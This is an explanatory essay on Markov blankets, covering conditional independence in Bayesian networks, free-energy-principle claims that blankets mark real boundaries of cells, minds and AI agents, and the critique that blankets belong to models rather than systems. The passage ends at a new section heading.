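# Markov blankets and the boundaries of AI agents

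## What a Markov blanket is in a Bayesian network, and what a claim about a real boundary adds

A Markov blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, make two other sets of variables statistically independent of each other. The idea comes from Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). Statisticians and machine-learning researchers still use it to work out which facts bear on a question and which ones a program can ignore. Neuroscientists, philosophers and engineers have since taken a Markov blanket to mark the boundary between an organism, a mind or an AI agent and its surroundings.

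An engineer who has built a chatbot might know of no channel between the program and its users except text input and output, call this interface a Markov blanket, and conclude that the agent ends there. People who build agents do reason this way, most openly in active inference, an approach from neuroscience that treats perception and action as a single process of statistical inference. *Reactive Environments for Active Inference Agents with RxEnvironments.jl* (2024), which presents software for simulating such agents, calls an agent's sensors and actuators its "boundary" and states that this boundary coincides with a Markov blanket. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) describes the blanket as the interface between agent and environment, and claims that an agent without one would dissolve into its surroundings, which the paper equates with death.

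Whether the engineer is right depends on how much she is claiming. "This is a Markov blanket" can be a claim about probabilities, about causes, or about what the agent is. The claim about probabilities has an exact definition, and much of the authority of the other two comes from it.

### Conditional independence and the alarm network

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, for someone who already knows the third, learning one tells nothing more about the other. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, state this for whole sets of variables. X and Y are independent given Z when

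$$P(x, y \mid z) = P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)$$

for all values x, y and z with $P(z) > 0$. Where $P(y \mid z)$ is not zero, dividing both sides by it gives $P(x \mid y, z) = P(x \mid z)$. Whoever knows z can skip y.

A Bayesian network is a graph without cycles whose nodes are variables and whose arrows encode how their joint probability factorises. Each node contributes one factor, its probability given its parents, which are the nodes with arrows pointing into it. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, illustrate this with a version of an old textbook example of Pearl's. A householder has an alarm (a) that reacts to motion (m). A burglar (b) can cause the motion, but so can the neighbour's cat (c). Surges in the electricity supply (e) can also set the alarm off. Two neighbours, Gloria (g) and John (j), have promised to telephone if they hear it,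 though John has tinnitus (t) and sometimes calls when there was no alarm at all. The joint probability of the eight variables is then

$$p(c)\,p(b)\,p(e)\,p(t)\,p(m \mid c, b)\,p(a \mid e, m)\,p(g \mid a)\,p(j \mid a, t).$$

(The equation as Bruineberg and colleagues print it omits the factor p(t), which is needed because tinnitus is also a node.) For eight yes-or-no variables, the network needs 18 free probabilities, whereas an unrestricted table needs 255.

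Three patterns of arrows produce all the independences in such a graph. The cat, the motion and the alarm form a chain. Learning that the cat is there makes the alarm more likely, but if the householder already knows that something moved, learning that it was the cat doesn't change the probability of the alarm. Gloria's call and John's call have a common cause, the alarm. If one of them calls, the other probably will too, but once the householder knows for certain that the alarm went off, Gloria's call doesn't change the probability that John will call.

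Motion and electricity have a common effect, the alarm, so the pattern is reversed. Power surges and prowling cats are unrelated, and learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other until the householder knows the alarm has sounded. Then a surge would explain the alarm and make motion less likely, while ruling out a surge would make motion more likely. Pearl's book calls this "explaining away". As Pearl and colleagues point out, learning of any later consequence of a common effect also links its causes, so a call from Gloria would link motion and electricity even if the householder hadn't heard the alarm.

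The d-separation test combines these patterns to handle larger graphs. A set Z blocks a path between two nodes if Z contains a chain node or common cause on the path, or if the path has a common effect and Z contains neither that effect nor anything downstream of it. If Z blocks every path between two nodes, they are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises on the graph.

### Parents, children and co-parents

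Pearl and colleagues define a Markov blanket of a node as a set of variables whose values, once known, make the node independent of all variables outside the set. By the d-separation test, the node's parents, children, and co-parents (its children's other parents) form such a set.

Motion has the cat and the burglar as parents, the alarm as its child, and electricity as a co-parent, because electricity also affects the alarm. Its blanket is {cat, burglar, alarm, electricity}. Gloria, John and the tinnitus are outside it. John's call has two parents and no children, so its blanket is {alarm, tinnitus}. Someone who knows whether the alarm went off and how bad John's tinnitus is today can work out the probability that he will call, and knowing about burglars, cats, power lines or Gloria won't improve the estimate.

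The blanket has to include co-parents because of the common-effect pattern, even though electricity neither causes motion nor results from it. Suppose that, given what the householder knows about the cat and the burglar, the chance of motion is 10%. Suppose surges also happen 10% of the time, and that the alarm sounds whenever there is motion or a surge, and only then. The alarm then has a 19% chance of sounding. When it does, the probability of motion rises from 10% to about 53% (0.10 divided by 0.19). If the electricity company then reports a surge, the probability falls back to 10%, and if it reports no surge, the probability rises to 100%. So parents and children alone do not shield a node, because including the child in the blanket opens a path to the co-parent, which closes only if the co-parent is included too.

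The recipe works for groups of nodes too. *Two generalizations of Markov blankets* (Cohen and Parmentier, 2019) defines blankets for sets and uses the terms "inner" and "outer" boundary of a set, which shows how naturally spatial language comes. But a set can have a blanket even if nobody would call it a thing, as with the neighbour's cat and John's tinnitus. Their children are the motion and John's call, and the co-parents are the burglar and the alarm, so {motion, John's call, burglar, alarm} is a blanket that separates the cat and the tinnitus from Gloria and the electricity supply. Every node and every set of nodes in a Bayesian network has a blanket, however arbitrary the set. The set of all the other variables always qualifies, because it leaves nothing outside to be independent of.

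That universality was not a problem for Pearl, who wanted to reduce what a program must know to infer a variable. He and his co-authors wrote that "permission to ignore gives reasoning systems the power to act" on local information. Bruineberg and colleagues trace the same use in variational inference, a family of methods that replace an intractable probability calculation with an approximation that a computer can improve step by step. In its mean-field form, the program updates one group of variables at a time, and each update needs averages over only that group's blanket. Statisticians also use blankets to choose predictors. *Computational causal discovery for post-traumatic stress in police officers*, for instance, looks for the smallest set of variables that predicts an outcome as well as possible. In all of this work, a blanket is a list of what is relevant to an estimate, as the alarm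 and the tinnitus are to John's call, and not something that encloses it.

### When there is more than one minimal blanket

If blankets are to mark edges, it matters whether a variable has only one. In the loose sense of the word, a variable can have many, since adding variables to a blanket gives another blanket. A minimal blanket is one with no proper subset that is also a blanket. Pearl called this a "Markov boundary", though Bruineberg and colleagues, like Cohen and Parmentier, use "blanket" to mean only the minimal kind. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) notes that a minimal blanket always exists. It is empty when the variable is independent of all the others together, and a variable can have more than one minimal blanket.

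A variable can have several minimal blankets when other variables are exact copies of each other. Let X be a switch that is on half the time. Two indicator lamps, Y1 and Y2, glow exactly when the switch is on, so both always equal X. A pump depends only on the switch, and runs 90% of the time when the switch is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Someone who knows the switch position learns nothing more about the pump from the lamps. Someone who sees Y1 glowing also puts the chance that the pump is running at 90%, and learns nothing more about it by checking Y2 or the switch. The same is true of Y2, so {X}, {Y1} and {Y2} are three different minimal blankets of the pump.

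The graph does not show this, because its arrows run from the switch to the lamps and the pump, so taking the parents, children and co-parents gives only {X}. Cohen and Parmentier can prove that their blanket is unique because they require it to be a blanket in every distribution that factorises on the graph, including those with faulty lamps. A particular distribution can have several blankets.

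Each variable has exactly one minimal blanket if every combination of values has a probability above zero, a well-known condition called strict positivity. *Efficient Bayesian network structure learning via local Markov boundary search* (2021) gives this result for yes-or-no variables and extends it to continuous variables with a strictly positive density. The switch and lamps violate the condition because "Y1 on, Y2 off" never happens.

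A variable has only one minimal blanket in a strictly positive distribution because all such distributions obey a rule that Pearl and colleagues call intersection. Suppose Y adds no information about X once Z and W are known, and W adds none once Z and Y are known. By intersection, Y and W together add no information about X once Z is known. Now suppose X had two different minimal blankets, M1 and M2. The variables found only in M2 would be irrelevant to X given M1, and those found only in M1 would be irrelevant given M2. By intersection, both groups would be irrelevant given the variables that M1 and M2 share. The shared variables would then already form a blanket, so M1 and M2 would not be minimal. The argument fails for the lamps because they violate intersection: each lamp adds no information once the other is seen, but together they are informative to someone who has seen neither.

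Strict positivity is sufficient but not necessary for intersection to hold, and *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) surveys other conditions under which it does. How often real data violate these conditions varies by field. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* studies lists of genes that predict a trait. It proves that a list predicts as well as possible without redundancy if and only if it is a minimal blanket of the trait, so two different lists of that quality are two minimal blankets. For embeddings, the vectors of numbers that represent words and images in machine learning, *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings* reports that intersection rarely holds under the geometric counterpart of independence it uses.

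A tiny change in how the outcome depends on the variables can remove some of these ties. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) considers data that are shares of a whole. Suppose four shares add up to one, and an outcome depends on the sum of the first two, plus some noise. The last two shares determine the same sum, so either pair is a minimal blanket. If the outcome instead depends on the first share plus 0.999 times the second, the tie disappears, except for trivial blankets that contain every share but one.

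Noise can also reduce several minimal blankets to one, and which one remains depends on where the noise is added. *Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) proves that if a variable has several minimal blankets, adding a little noise to every variable outside one of them makes that one unique. Suppose the readings of the switch and of lamp Y2 are wrong 1% of the time, at random, while lamp Y1 stays perfect. Then {Y1} is the pump's only minimal blanket, although the pump is running with probability 89.2% when the switch reads "on", against 90% when lamp Y1 is on. If the errors are in the two lamps instead, {X} is the only minimal blanket. Because the definition is exact, a difference of less than one percentage point can determine which variable is the blanket.

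Any of these blankets will do for prediction, but having several is a problem for an engineer who needs to locate an agent's boundary. Software constantly makes perfect copies, and the same message may be on a user's screen, in a server's memory and in a log file. If the copies never differ, conditional independence gives no reason to place the agent's boundary at one rather than another.

### Statistical, causal and real-boundary claims

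A statistical claim is that a set of variables is a Markov blanket in a given probability distribution over given variables. For example, it is true that {alarm, tinnitus} is a blanket of John's call in the eight-variable network, but the claim covers only those eight variables. Bruineberg and colleagues mention that the battery in John's phone might also affect whether he rings. If we add the battery to the network as another cause of his call, {alarm, tinnitus} is no longer a blanket of the call.

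A causal claim is stronger. It is true only if no influence passes between inside and outside except through the blanket, even when someone intervenes on variables by setting their values from outside instead of just observing them. Statistically, lamp Y1 shields the pump from the switch as well as anything could. But if someone unscrews the bulb, the pump carries on as before, and if they then flip the switch, the pump responds. Influence reaches the pump without passing through the lamp, so the causal claim is false of {Y1}. It is true of {X}, but observing the intact machine could not reveal this difference.

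Researchers who infer causes from a blanket therefore make further assumptions. According to the study of police officers, a minimal blanket contains an outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects "in the majority of distributions, and when confounding is restricted", meaning that hidden common causes are limited. The study still uses the term "putative causes" because nobody in it changed a suspected cause to see how the outcome responded.

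To claim that a boundary is real is to claim that the division belongs to the system itself and does not depend on who describes it or with which variables. The surface of a tennis ball is an example. Probability theory has no vocabulary for this claim, but philosophy does. Smith and Varzi (1997), in *Fiat and Bona Fide Boundaries*, distinguish boundaries that people draw from boundaries that they find. A bona fide boundary rests on a physical discontinuity or a difference in quality, such as a change of material, texture or electric charge. Planets and tennis balls have bona fide boundaries. A fiat boundary exists because somebody drew it, on a map or only in thought, where there is no break in the underlying material. The border of a postal district and the equator of a perfectly uniform sphere are fiat boundaries. Smith (2019), in *Drawing Boundaries*, roughly translates "fiat" as "human-demarcation-induced".

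Many things have edges of both kinds. The North Sea has real shores, but its boundary with the Atlantic is only a line that people agreed on. Although people choose fiat boundaries, these are not imaginary, and they can be useful, stable and well placed. Smith and Varzi observe that people kill each other over fiat borders, and that there are usually good reasons of topography, economics or military strategy for their placement.

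A Markov blanket can satisfy the causal claim and still fall on a fiat line, which, like the equator, marks no break in the thing it divides. Suppose ten people in a row pass a rumour along, each hearing it only from the person before. Persons 4 and 7 form a Markov blanket for persons 5 and 6. The causal claim also holds, because people earlier in the row can affect 5 and 6 only through 4, and 5 and 6 can affect people later in the row only through 7. Yet nothing in the row marks off 5 and 6 as a unit. Persons 3 and 8 bound the group from 4 to 7 just as well, and any other two people with somebody between them also bound a group.

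Some philosophers doubt that any boundary is wholly independent of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004, revised 2026) describes the worry that the surface of an ordinary object is a smooth outline people imagine around a swarm of particles, and that even the coastline of Britain depends partly on how people choose to measure it. Smith and Varzi partly concede the point, writing that from the standpoint of physics the surfaces of solid bodies belong to "the fiat world" too. The contrast between boundaries people find and boundaries they draw can survive in a more modest form. The tennis ball's skin need not be infinitely sharp, as long as something about the ball, the sudden change from rubber and felt to air, explains why everyone puts its edge in the same place. The row of ten people has no such feature around persons 5 and 6.

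Bruineberg and colleagues find what they call a persistent confusion in the move to this third claim. They use "Pearl blankets" for the tool of inference and "Friston blankets" for the boundaries in nature that appear in work on the free energy principle. That principle is Karl Friston's framework, in which a system with a Markov blanket can be described as if it inferred the causes of its sensory states. They think the mathematics of Pearl blankets can't establish the existence of Friston blankets without extra philosophical premises.

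The engineer's sentence about her chatbot can be read as any of three claims. As a statistical claim, it means that once someone has the full record of text in and text out, the program's internal variables carry no further information about the users and their world. As a causal claim, it means that nobody outside can alter those variables except by sending text. As a claim about a real boundary, it means that a colleague who drew the line elsewhere, say around both the program and the database it consults, would be wrong about where the agent ends.

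## The view that a Markov blanket is what sets a system apart from its surroundings

The claim that a Markov blanket marks a real boundary has had defenders for more than a decade. Most of them work on the free energy principle, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston and philosophers such as Maxwell Ramstead, Michael Kirchhoff and Jakob Hohwy. They begin by asking what it takes for there to be a thing at all, whether or not it is alive or an agent.

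### Why a thing would need a blanket

A distinct thing must differ from its surroundings. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, takes this difference to be statistical, meaning that a thing has states of its own that are separable from the states of everything else. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) argue in *On Bayesian Mechanics* that if everything acted directly on everything else, as in a gas, nobody could distinguish one thing from the others. A persisting thing must therefore lack direct links with most of the world. It can't lack links altogether, or it would have no surroundings to respond to, so some states must carry all the influence between the thing and its surroundings. On this view, those states are a Markov blanket.

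A Markov blanket consists of sensory states, which carry influence from external states to internal states, and active states, which carry influence the other way. Friston (2013) illustrates these four groups of states with a living cell in *Life as we know it*.

| Group | Symbol | In a cell | Its changes depend directly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | η | the fluid around the cell | η, s, a |
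| Sensory | s | the surface of the membrane | η, s, a |
| Active | a | the protein filaments under the membrane | s, a, μ |
| Internal | μ | the contents of the cell | s, a, μ |

The outside can change the inside, but only by way of the sensory states, and the inside can change the outside only by way of the active states. The statistical condition is the familiar one from Bayesian networks, with the blanket as the set of known variables:

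$$p(\eta, \mu \mid s, a) = p(\eta \mid s, a)\, p(\mu \mid s, a).$$

If the state of the membrane is known, learning the contents of the cell gives no further information about the fluid, and vice versa. The equation describes probabilities rather than the influences shown in the table. Friston's 2013 paper treats the equation as a consequence of short-range influence, but other researchers dispute that inference.

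Friston argued in 2013 that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. Things that do have a blanket can contain others. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of cells, which enclose those of nuclei. By 2019 Friston had built this nesting into the theory. In this version, the states of a thing at one scale are mixtures of the blanket states of smaller things, and those smaller things have blankets too, "all the way down", so there is no need to specify what the smallest things are.

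In passages that Bruineberg and colleagues quote, Hohwy concludes that an agent can only infer what lies beyond its blanket, and holds that "the agent disappears" if the blanket breaks down.

### From a blanket to "as if" inference

Friston's larger claim is that anything with a blanket will look as though it were inferring the causes of what it senses. The derivation in Friston's 2013 paper starts with a system whose state x, made up of all four groups, drifts in a way that depends on where it is and also suffers random jolts ω:

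$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \omega.$$

Assume that the system settles into a stable pattern, so that the share of time it spends in each state over the long run gives a fixed probability p(x). The jolts keep scattering the system away from its usual states. Since the pattern stays the same, the drift must keep carrying it back. In the simplest case, where the coefficients are constant, the drift has the form

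$$f(x) = (\Gamma + R)\,\nabla \ln p(x),$$

where Γ measures the strength of the noise and R adds a circular motion among equally probable states. The system climbs towards its more probable states, though by a winding path.

The blanket matters at this step because, according to the table, the drift of the internal and active states doesn't depend directly on the external states. Averaging the equation over the external states that could accompany given values of s, a and μ therefore leaves that drift unchanged and removes the external states from the right-hand side. The right-hand side then describes a climb up p(s, a, μ), or equivalently a descent on −ln p(s, a, μ), which is called surprisal. Surprisal is high for states that the system seldom visits, such as being on dry land for a fish.

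So far, the mathematics says only that a system tends towards the states it usually occupies. The talk of inference comes from an interpretation of the internal states. Attach to each internal state μ a probability distribution q(η | μ) over external states, and define

$$F = -\ln p(s, a, \mu) + D\big[\,q(\eta \mid \mu)\,\big\|\,p(\eta \mid s, a, \mu)\,\big].$$

D measures how far q is from the distribution that an ideal reasoner would assign to the external states after seeing all the other states. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions match. F is the variational free energy, which variational inference minimises. If q always matches the ideal reasoner's distribution, F equals the surprisal, so a system that reduces one reduces the other. An observer can then describe the internal states as holding correct beliefs about the outside world, and the active states as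 keeping the system within its usual bounds.

Under the blanket condition, the ideal reasoner's distribution depends only on the blanket, while q depends only on the internal state, so the two agree only if the internal state tracks the blanket. Suppose that when a cell's receptors give the reading s, the sugar level outside averages 0.8s and the level of some molecule inside averages 0.5s, both relative to their usual values. Multiplying the average inside level for that reading by 1.6 then gives the average sugar level outside. In the theory's vocabulary, this multiplication is a "synchronisation map", and the molecule encodes a belief about the sugar.

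Suppose the molecule never responds to the receptors or to anything else. It is still independent of the sugar given the blanket, but no function of its level gives the sugar level. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, write that a synchronisation map exists whenever a blanket does. The inert molecule is a counterexample, at least without further assumptions. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, draws on a 2023 paper by Friston and others and lists the blanket, a steady state and synchronisation as separate conditions.

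None of this requires the cell to calculate anything, just as a thrown ball follows its path without calculating it. Ramstead and colleagues claim only that cells and brains behave "as if" they perform inference. In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, they go further and argue that nobody can meaningfully distinguish a system that performs inference from one that merely looks as if it does without breaking the blanket.

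### The simulation of 128 particles

In his 2013 paper, Friston also tried to show blankets arising on their own, by simulating what he called a primordial soup of 128 particles moving in a plane. Each particle had a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" quantities that followed the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaotic behaviour. Particles repelled each other strongly at close range, and those with matching electrochemical states also attracted each other, though more weakly. Friction slowed the particles down, and a bowl-shaped force pulled them towards the centre. Particles less than one unit apart usually influenced each other's electrochemistry too. However, Friston made a random third of all the particles "closed", which meant that neighbours could affect their electrochemistry but they could not affect their neighbours'.

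He ran the soup for 2,048 simulated seconds, and recorded in a matrix A which particles had interacted at least once in the last 256. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if particle j influenced particle i, and 0 otherwise. From A he built a second matrix,

$$B = A + A^{T} + A^{T}A.$$

Let χ be a list with a 1 for every particle in some group and a 0 for every other particle. Then Aχ picks out the group's children, Aᵀχ its parents, and AᵀAχ the parents of its children. Multiplying χ by B thus applies the Bayesian-network rule for finding a Markov blanket to the particles in the soup.

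The method needs a starting group of internal particles. To choose them, Friston computed the principal eigenvector of B, which scores each particle by how strongly it belongs to the most densely connected cluster, and took the eight with the highest scores. He then used B to find their blanket, which he split into sensory and active particles according to whether external particles influenced them. He counted 82 particles as external, leaving 38 in the blanket.

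The eight internal particles clustered together, surrounded by the blanket particles. The active blanket particles supported the sensory ones, which were exposed to the outside. This arrangement reminded Friston of a cell, whose skeleton supports the receptors in its membrane. The closed particles had drifted to the edge of the soup, and no run produced a closed internal particle.

To look for signs of inference, he checked whether electrochemical activity inside the cluster predicted movement outside it. For five external particles, the link was stronger than any he found after reversing the external record in time. He put the probability of this happening by chance at about one in 2,000. The best-predicted particle was also the farthest away. He then damaged the cluster by making its sensory, active or internal particles closed. The undamaged cluster held its arrangement for another 512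 seconds, but after each kind of damage it fell apart and internal particles escaped into the surroundings.

The damage runs are the paper's best evidence that the cluster is more than a pattern on a plot, because the cluster's survival depended on the links that Friston cut. But he reports damage only to this cluster, with no comparison group of the same size elsewhere in the soup.

### How much the method put in

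Several features of Friston's result follow from choices he made in advance. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that his matrix records only electrochemical influence, although the particles also push and pull each other, and that he gives no reason for leaving those forces out. A closed particle has no outgoing links in the matrix, but it can still push its neighbours. Including these forces would add links to the matrix, and the same eight particles could then have a different blanket.

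Friston also chose the number eight. In the doctoral thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2017) calls the number arbitrary and notes that the method always yields exactly one entity at each moment. Even in a soup that behaved like a gas, eight particles would still score highest. Any eight particles would also have a blanket, because every set of nodes in a network has one. The ring is expected too, because particles influence each other only at short range, which means the parents, children and co-parents of any compact group must lie near it. Eight neighbouring particles from almost anywhere in the soup would also have a ring.

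Biehl's other objection is more serious for a theory of things that persist. The method finds a blanket at a moment, but it doesn't explain why the blankets at one moment and the next belong to the same thing. If the links in one cluster weakened while those in another grew stronger, the eight top scores would move to the second cluster, and the method would treat this as one entity that had changed all its parts at once. Friston's damage runs avoid the problem because they follow the same particles throughout. Following the same particles wouldn't work for an organism, which replaces its matter while remaining the same organism. Biehl proposes to start instead from patterns that already extend over time, and to count a pattern as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable.

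Friston conceded that any system can have "a multitude of partitions and Markov blankets". He conjectured that living things have the blankets with the lowest entropy, which are roughly those that vary least. He then admitted that low entropy alone could not distinguish living things, since a stone varies less than an animal.

Pearson found the same multitude in a 2026 experiment on a system where the things are easy to see. In a well-known model of two reacting and diffusing chemicals, spots form that grow, divide, compete for material and die. Pearson measured how much the concentration inside a spot reveals about the concentration just outside, and then how much it still reveals when the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge is known. The second figure would be zero if the flow were a blanket, but it was higher than the first, at 0.19 bits against 0.11. The flow is a common effect of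 the concentrations on both sides, so knowing it adds a dependence between them, as knowing about the alarm did for motion and electricity. Knowing the concentrations at the edge reduced the dependence by only about a fifth.

A thicker boundary did screen the spot: given the state of a surrounding band about as wide as the spot's radius, the inside carried less than 0.01 bits of information about what lay beyond. But Pearson repeated the measurement on disks of the same size in the gaps between spots, where there was no organism-like structure, and found that a band screened those disks too, even a thinner one. This is awkward for the argument from existence. The closer short-range influences come to making blankets inevitable, the less a blanket distinguishes a spot from a gap. A defender can fairly answer that chemical spots have no membrane and that cells might do better. Pearson also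 used averages over each region in a single model, so the result doesn't settle the matter for biology.

Pearson also computed a variational free energy for the spots. It rose before each division and fell afterwards, as one might hope to see in an organism that maintains itself. However, it also had a correlation of 0.93 with a crude measure of how far a spot's concentration profile departed from the average. The chemical equations contain no beliefs, so this pattern in free energy is poor evidence that a system has beliefs.

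### Real boundaries, and the charge of confusing map and territory

The strongest statement of this view comes from a debate about where the mind ends. Some philosophers put the boundary at the brain, and Hohwy uses a Markov blanket to argue for this. Others include the body, or the tools and customs that people think with. *Multiscale integration* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2019) rejects the search for a single boundary. It argues that cells, organs, whole organisms, and organisms together with their habitats all have blankets, and that all of these are boundaries of cognition. The paper says that its claims about boundaries "are ontological", and that its method lets biological systems "carve out their own boundaries". But it also says that which boundaries are most relevant depends on what researchers want to explain.

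Those two statements can both be true. A map-reader's purpose decides whether rivers or mountain ranges matter, but the rivers are real either way. The theory still needs some way to exclude boundaries that don't belong to any real thing. Ramstead and colleagues count as a system any set of states with a "robust enough" conditional independence. Persons 5 and 6 in the row passing on a rumour meet that requirement perfectly, but they don't form a unit. Having a blanket therefore isn't enough to make something a real thing, even if every real thing has one.

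Bruineberg and colleagues object more generally that this literature mistakes a feature of the scientist's map for a feature of the territory. Ramstead first replied in *The empire strikes back* (2021) that their "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets" are one construct in two mathematical settings, and that a reader is free to treat the free energy principle as a modelling tool. In the full reply a year later, Ramstead and colleagues distinguish two models. The first is the scientist's model, which is the joint probability of all four groups of states. Within it, the internal states behave like a second model, which represents the external states. Ramstead and colleagues therefore see no confusion in saying that a cell models its surroundings, because the scientist is using a map to describe something in the territory that acts like a map.

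They also argue that the scientist's map, a free-energy model, is the best one available given what the scientist knows. Under the principle of maximum entropy, a scientist chooses the probability distribution that fits the known constraints and otherwise assumes as little as possible. Their reason is that minimising free energy is equivalent to maximising entropy under a suitable constraint.

The distinction between the two models is a good answer to the objection that "as if" inference rests on a confusion, but it doesn't address the doubt that the boundary belongs to the system, because both models presuppose the boundary. Ramstead and colleagues write that without a blanket to separate internal from external states, "there can be no map, and therefore, no fallacy". The argument from maximum entropy has the same gap, since the method finds the best distribution over variables and constraints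 that somebody has already chosen. Ramstead and colleagues accept that a poor choice of constraints gives a poor model. A restatement, *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024), keeps the reply but adds that mistaking the model for the world "remains possible in principle".

### Things by definition

*On Bayesian Mechanics* is more cautious about what exists. Ramstead and colleagues write there that the free energy principle "is not a metaphysical statement about what things 'really are'". It defines a thing, by stipulation, as whatever has the four-way division, and then works out how things in that sense behave. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?*, a 2020 paper by Ramstead, Friston and Inês Hipólito, had already described a blanket as something "we use to stipulatively individuate a system".

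The definition makes the theory much harder to refute. A gas without stable divisions is no longer a counterexample, since the theory doesn't apply to it. Ramstead and colleagues compare the free energy principle to the principle of stationary action in physics, which is mathematics that people use to derive models. Experiments can count against one of those models but not against the principle. Ramstead and colleagues also accept that stones count as "inferring" their surroundings. They think a principle that singled out living systems would bring back the old idea of a special life force.

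The argument from existence starts from something everyone accepts, that cells and people persist as distinct things, and concludes that they have Markov blankets. If "thing" just means "whatever has a blanket", the argument no longer shows that cells or people have them. Whether a cell is a thing in this sense becomes an open question, which researchers would have to answer by studying cells. *On Bayesian Mechanics* defines "thing" this way but doesn't always keep to the definition. It also says that anything which persists with a given structure must embody a model of its environment, which follows only for things in the defined sense. According to a footnote, the boundary states in some of the more interesting cases are not, strictly speaking, Markov blankets.

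The definition also doesn't settle the engineer's disagreement with her colleague. If the text channel and a line around the program and its database both meet the condition, then there are two systems under the definition, one inside the other, and no way to tell from it which one is the agent.

Some defenders have tried to restore the theory's scope by relaxing the definition of a blanket. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, says that essentially all systems with enough variables have blankets, provided that one accepts "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the objections to the earlier focus on "static" blankets. It argues that dynamic ones let researchers identify sensible boundaries even for objects whose edges move or are temporary. A candle flame, which Friston ruled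 out in 2013, could then have a blanket.

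## The view that a Markov blanket belongs to the model and not to the system

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that a Markov blanket exists only relative to a model, and that somebody has to choose the model first. On their view, better mathematics can't settle the disagreement between the engineer and her colleague about whether her agent ends at the text channel or at a line around the program and its database. Their article appeared with 35 commentaries, some by people it criticises, including Friston, Hohwy and Kirchhoff.

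### Contour lines and rivers

Bruineberg and colleagues think that Markov blankets started out as aids for working with a model, and that writers on the free energy principle came to treat them as parts of the system being modelled, as if the contour lines on a map were in the landscape like its rivers. In their terms, a Pearl blanket is an aid of this kind, and a Friston blanket is supposed to be a real part of the system.

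Writers can move quickly from describing a system with a Markov blanket to treating the blanket as part of the system. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2018 paper in which Micah Allen and Friston write that a system's boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket". On the next page, they write that the system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket", which treats the blanket as the boundary itself. Allen later sided with the critics in one of the commentaries, *The seductive allure of cargo cult computationalism* (2022), and listed a paper of his own as an example of the field's bad habits.

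Another symptom is that several papers say a blanket "induces" independence between inside and outside. A membrane might do that by stopping molecules, but when we call a set of variables a blanket, we only say that the independence holds, not why.

Bruineberg and colleagues trace the confusion to two research programmes that share a vocabulary. In "inference with a model", an organism uses a model of its surroundings to infer what is happening, and scientists try to discover which model it uses. One group, for example, recorded brain activity and eye movements to compare candidate models of active vision. Blankets can simplify the calculations, but nobody treats them as the boundary of a person. In "inference within a model", a researcher represents the organism and its surroundings in a single network and looks for the blanket that separates them, as Friston did with his simulated particles.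 Bruineberg and colleagues accept this as a toy model. People have long used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, to study self-production without claiming that real organisms are grids. Bruineberg and colleagues object when somebody applies the result to real organisms without further argument.

Ramstead replies that Pearl and Friston blankets are one construct in two settings, just as the number 1 is the same number among the whole numbers, where it has a next number, and among the real numbers, where it does not. In *What's special about space?*, Parr (2022) makes a similar point with three beads on a string, joined by springs. The position of the middle bead is a Markov blanket between the positions of the outer two. To read it as a boundary in space, Parr adds further conditions, such as a force that makes the beads unlikely to sit right next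 to each other. He concludes that a spatial boundary requires a special kind of model, not a special kind of blanket. Parr thereby answers the charge that there are two mathematical objects, but he also concedes most of what the critics want, because the middle bead is a boundary due to the extra conditions and not the independence.

### The doctor's hammer

Even when a model is reasonable, its Markov blankets can be in odd places. Bruineberg and colleagues show this with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps the tendon at a patient's knee with a hammer, motor neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, through a motor command from the brain, and somebody else can move the leg by kicking it. They model this as a network of seven variables, each with a blanket made up of its parents, children and co-parents.

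| Variable | Direct causes | Its Markov blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's intention | none | hammer |
| Patient's intention | none | motor command |
| Hammer | doctor's intention | doctor's intention, spinal neurons, motor command |
| Motor command | patient's intention | patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer |
| Spinal neurons | hammer, motor command | hammer, motor command, leg movement, outsider's kick |
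| Leg movement | spinal neurons, outsider's kick | spinal neurons, outsider's kick |
| Outsider's kick | none | leg movement, spinal neurons |

Suppose the patient's motor command is the internal state. The command and the hammer are both parents of the spinal neurons, so the hammer is a co-parent and belongs to the command's blanket. This is statistically correct, because if the spinal neurons have fired, learning that the doctor used the hammer makes a deliberate command less likely. But in Friston's four-way division, the hammer then counts as one of the patient's sensory states, which gives it the same role as the surface of a cell's membrane.

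Choosing different internal states doesn't help. If the spinal neurons are the internal states, their blanket includes the hammer and the outsider's kick, and the kick is grouped with the patient's own leg movement. If the internal states are everything that belongs to the patient (the intention, the command, the spinal neurons and the leg movement), the blanket is the hammer and the outsider's kick, so it contains no part of the patient.

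Bruineberg and colleagues argue that we must either keep the co-parents in the blanket and accept that a doctor's hammer can be part of a patient's boundary, or drop them and give up conditional independence as the test of where the boundary lies.

### Which variables, at what grain, from what data

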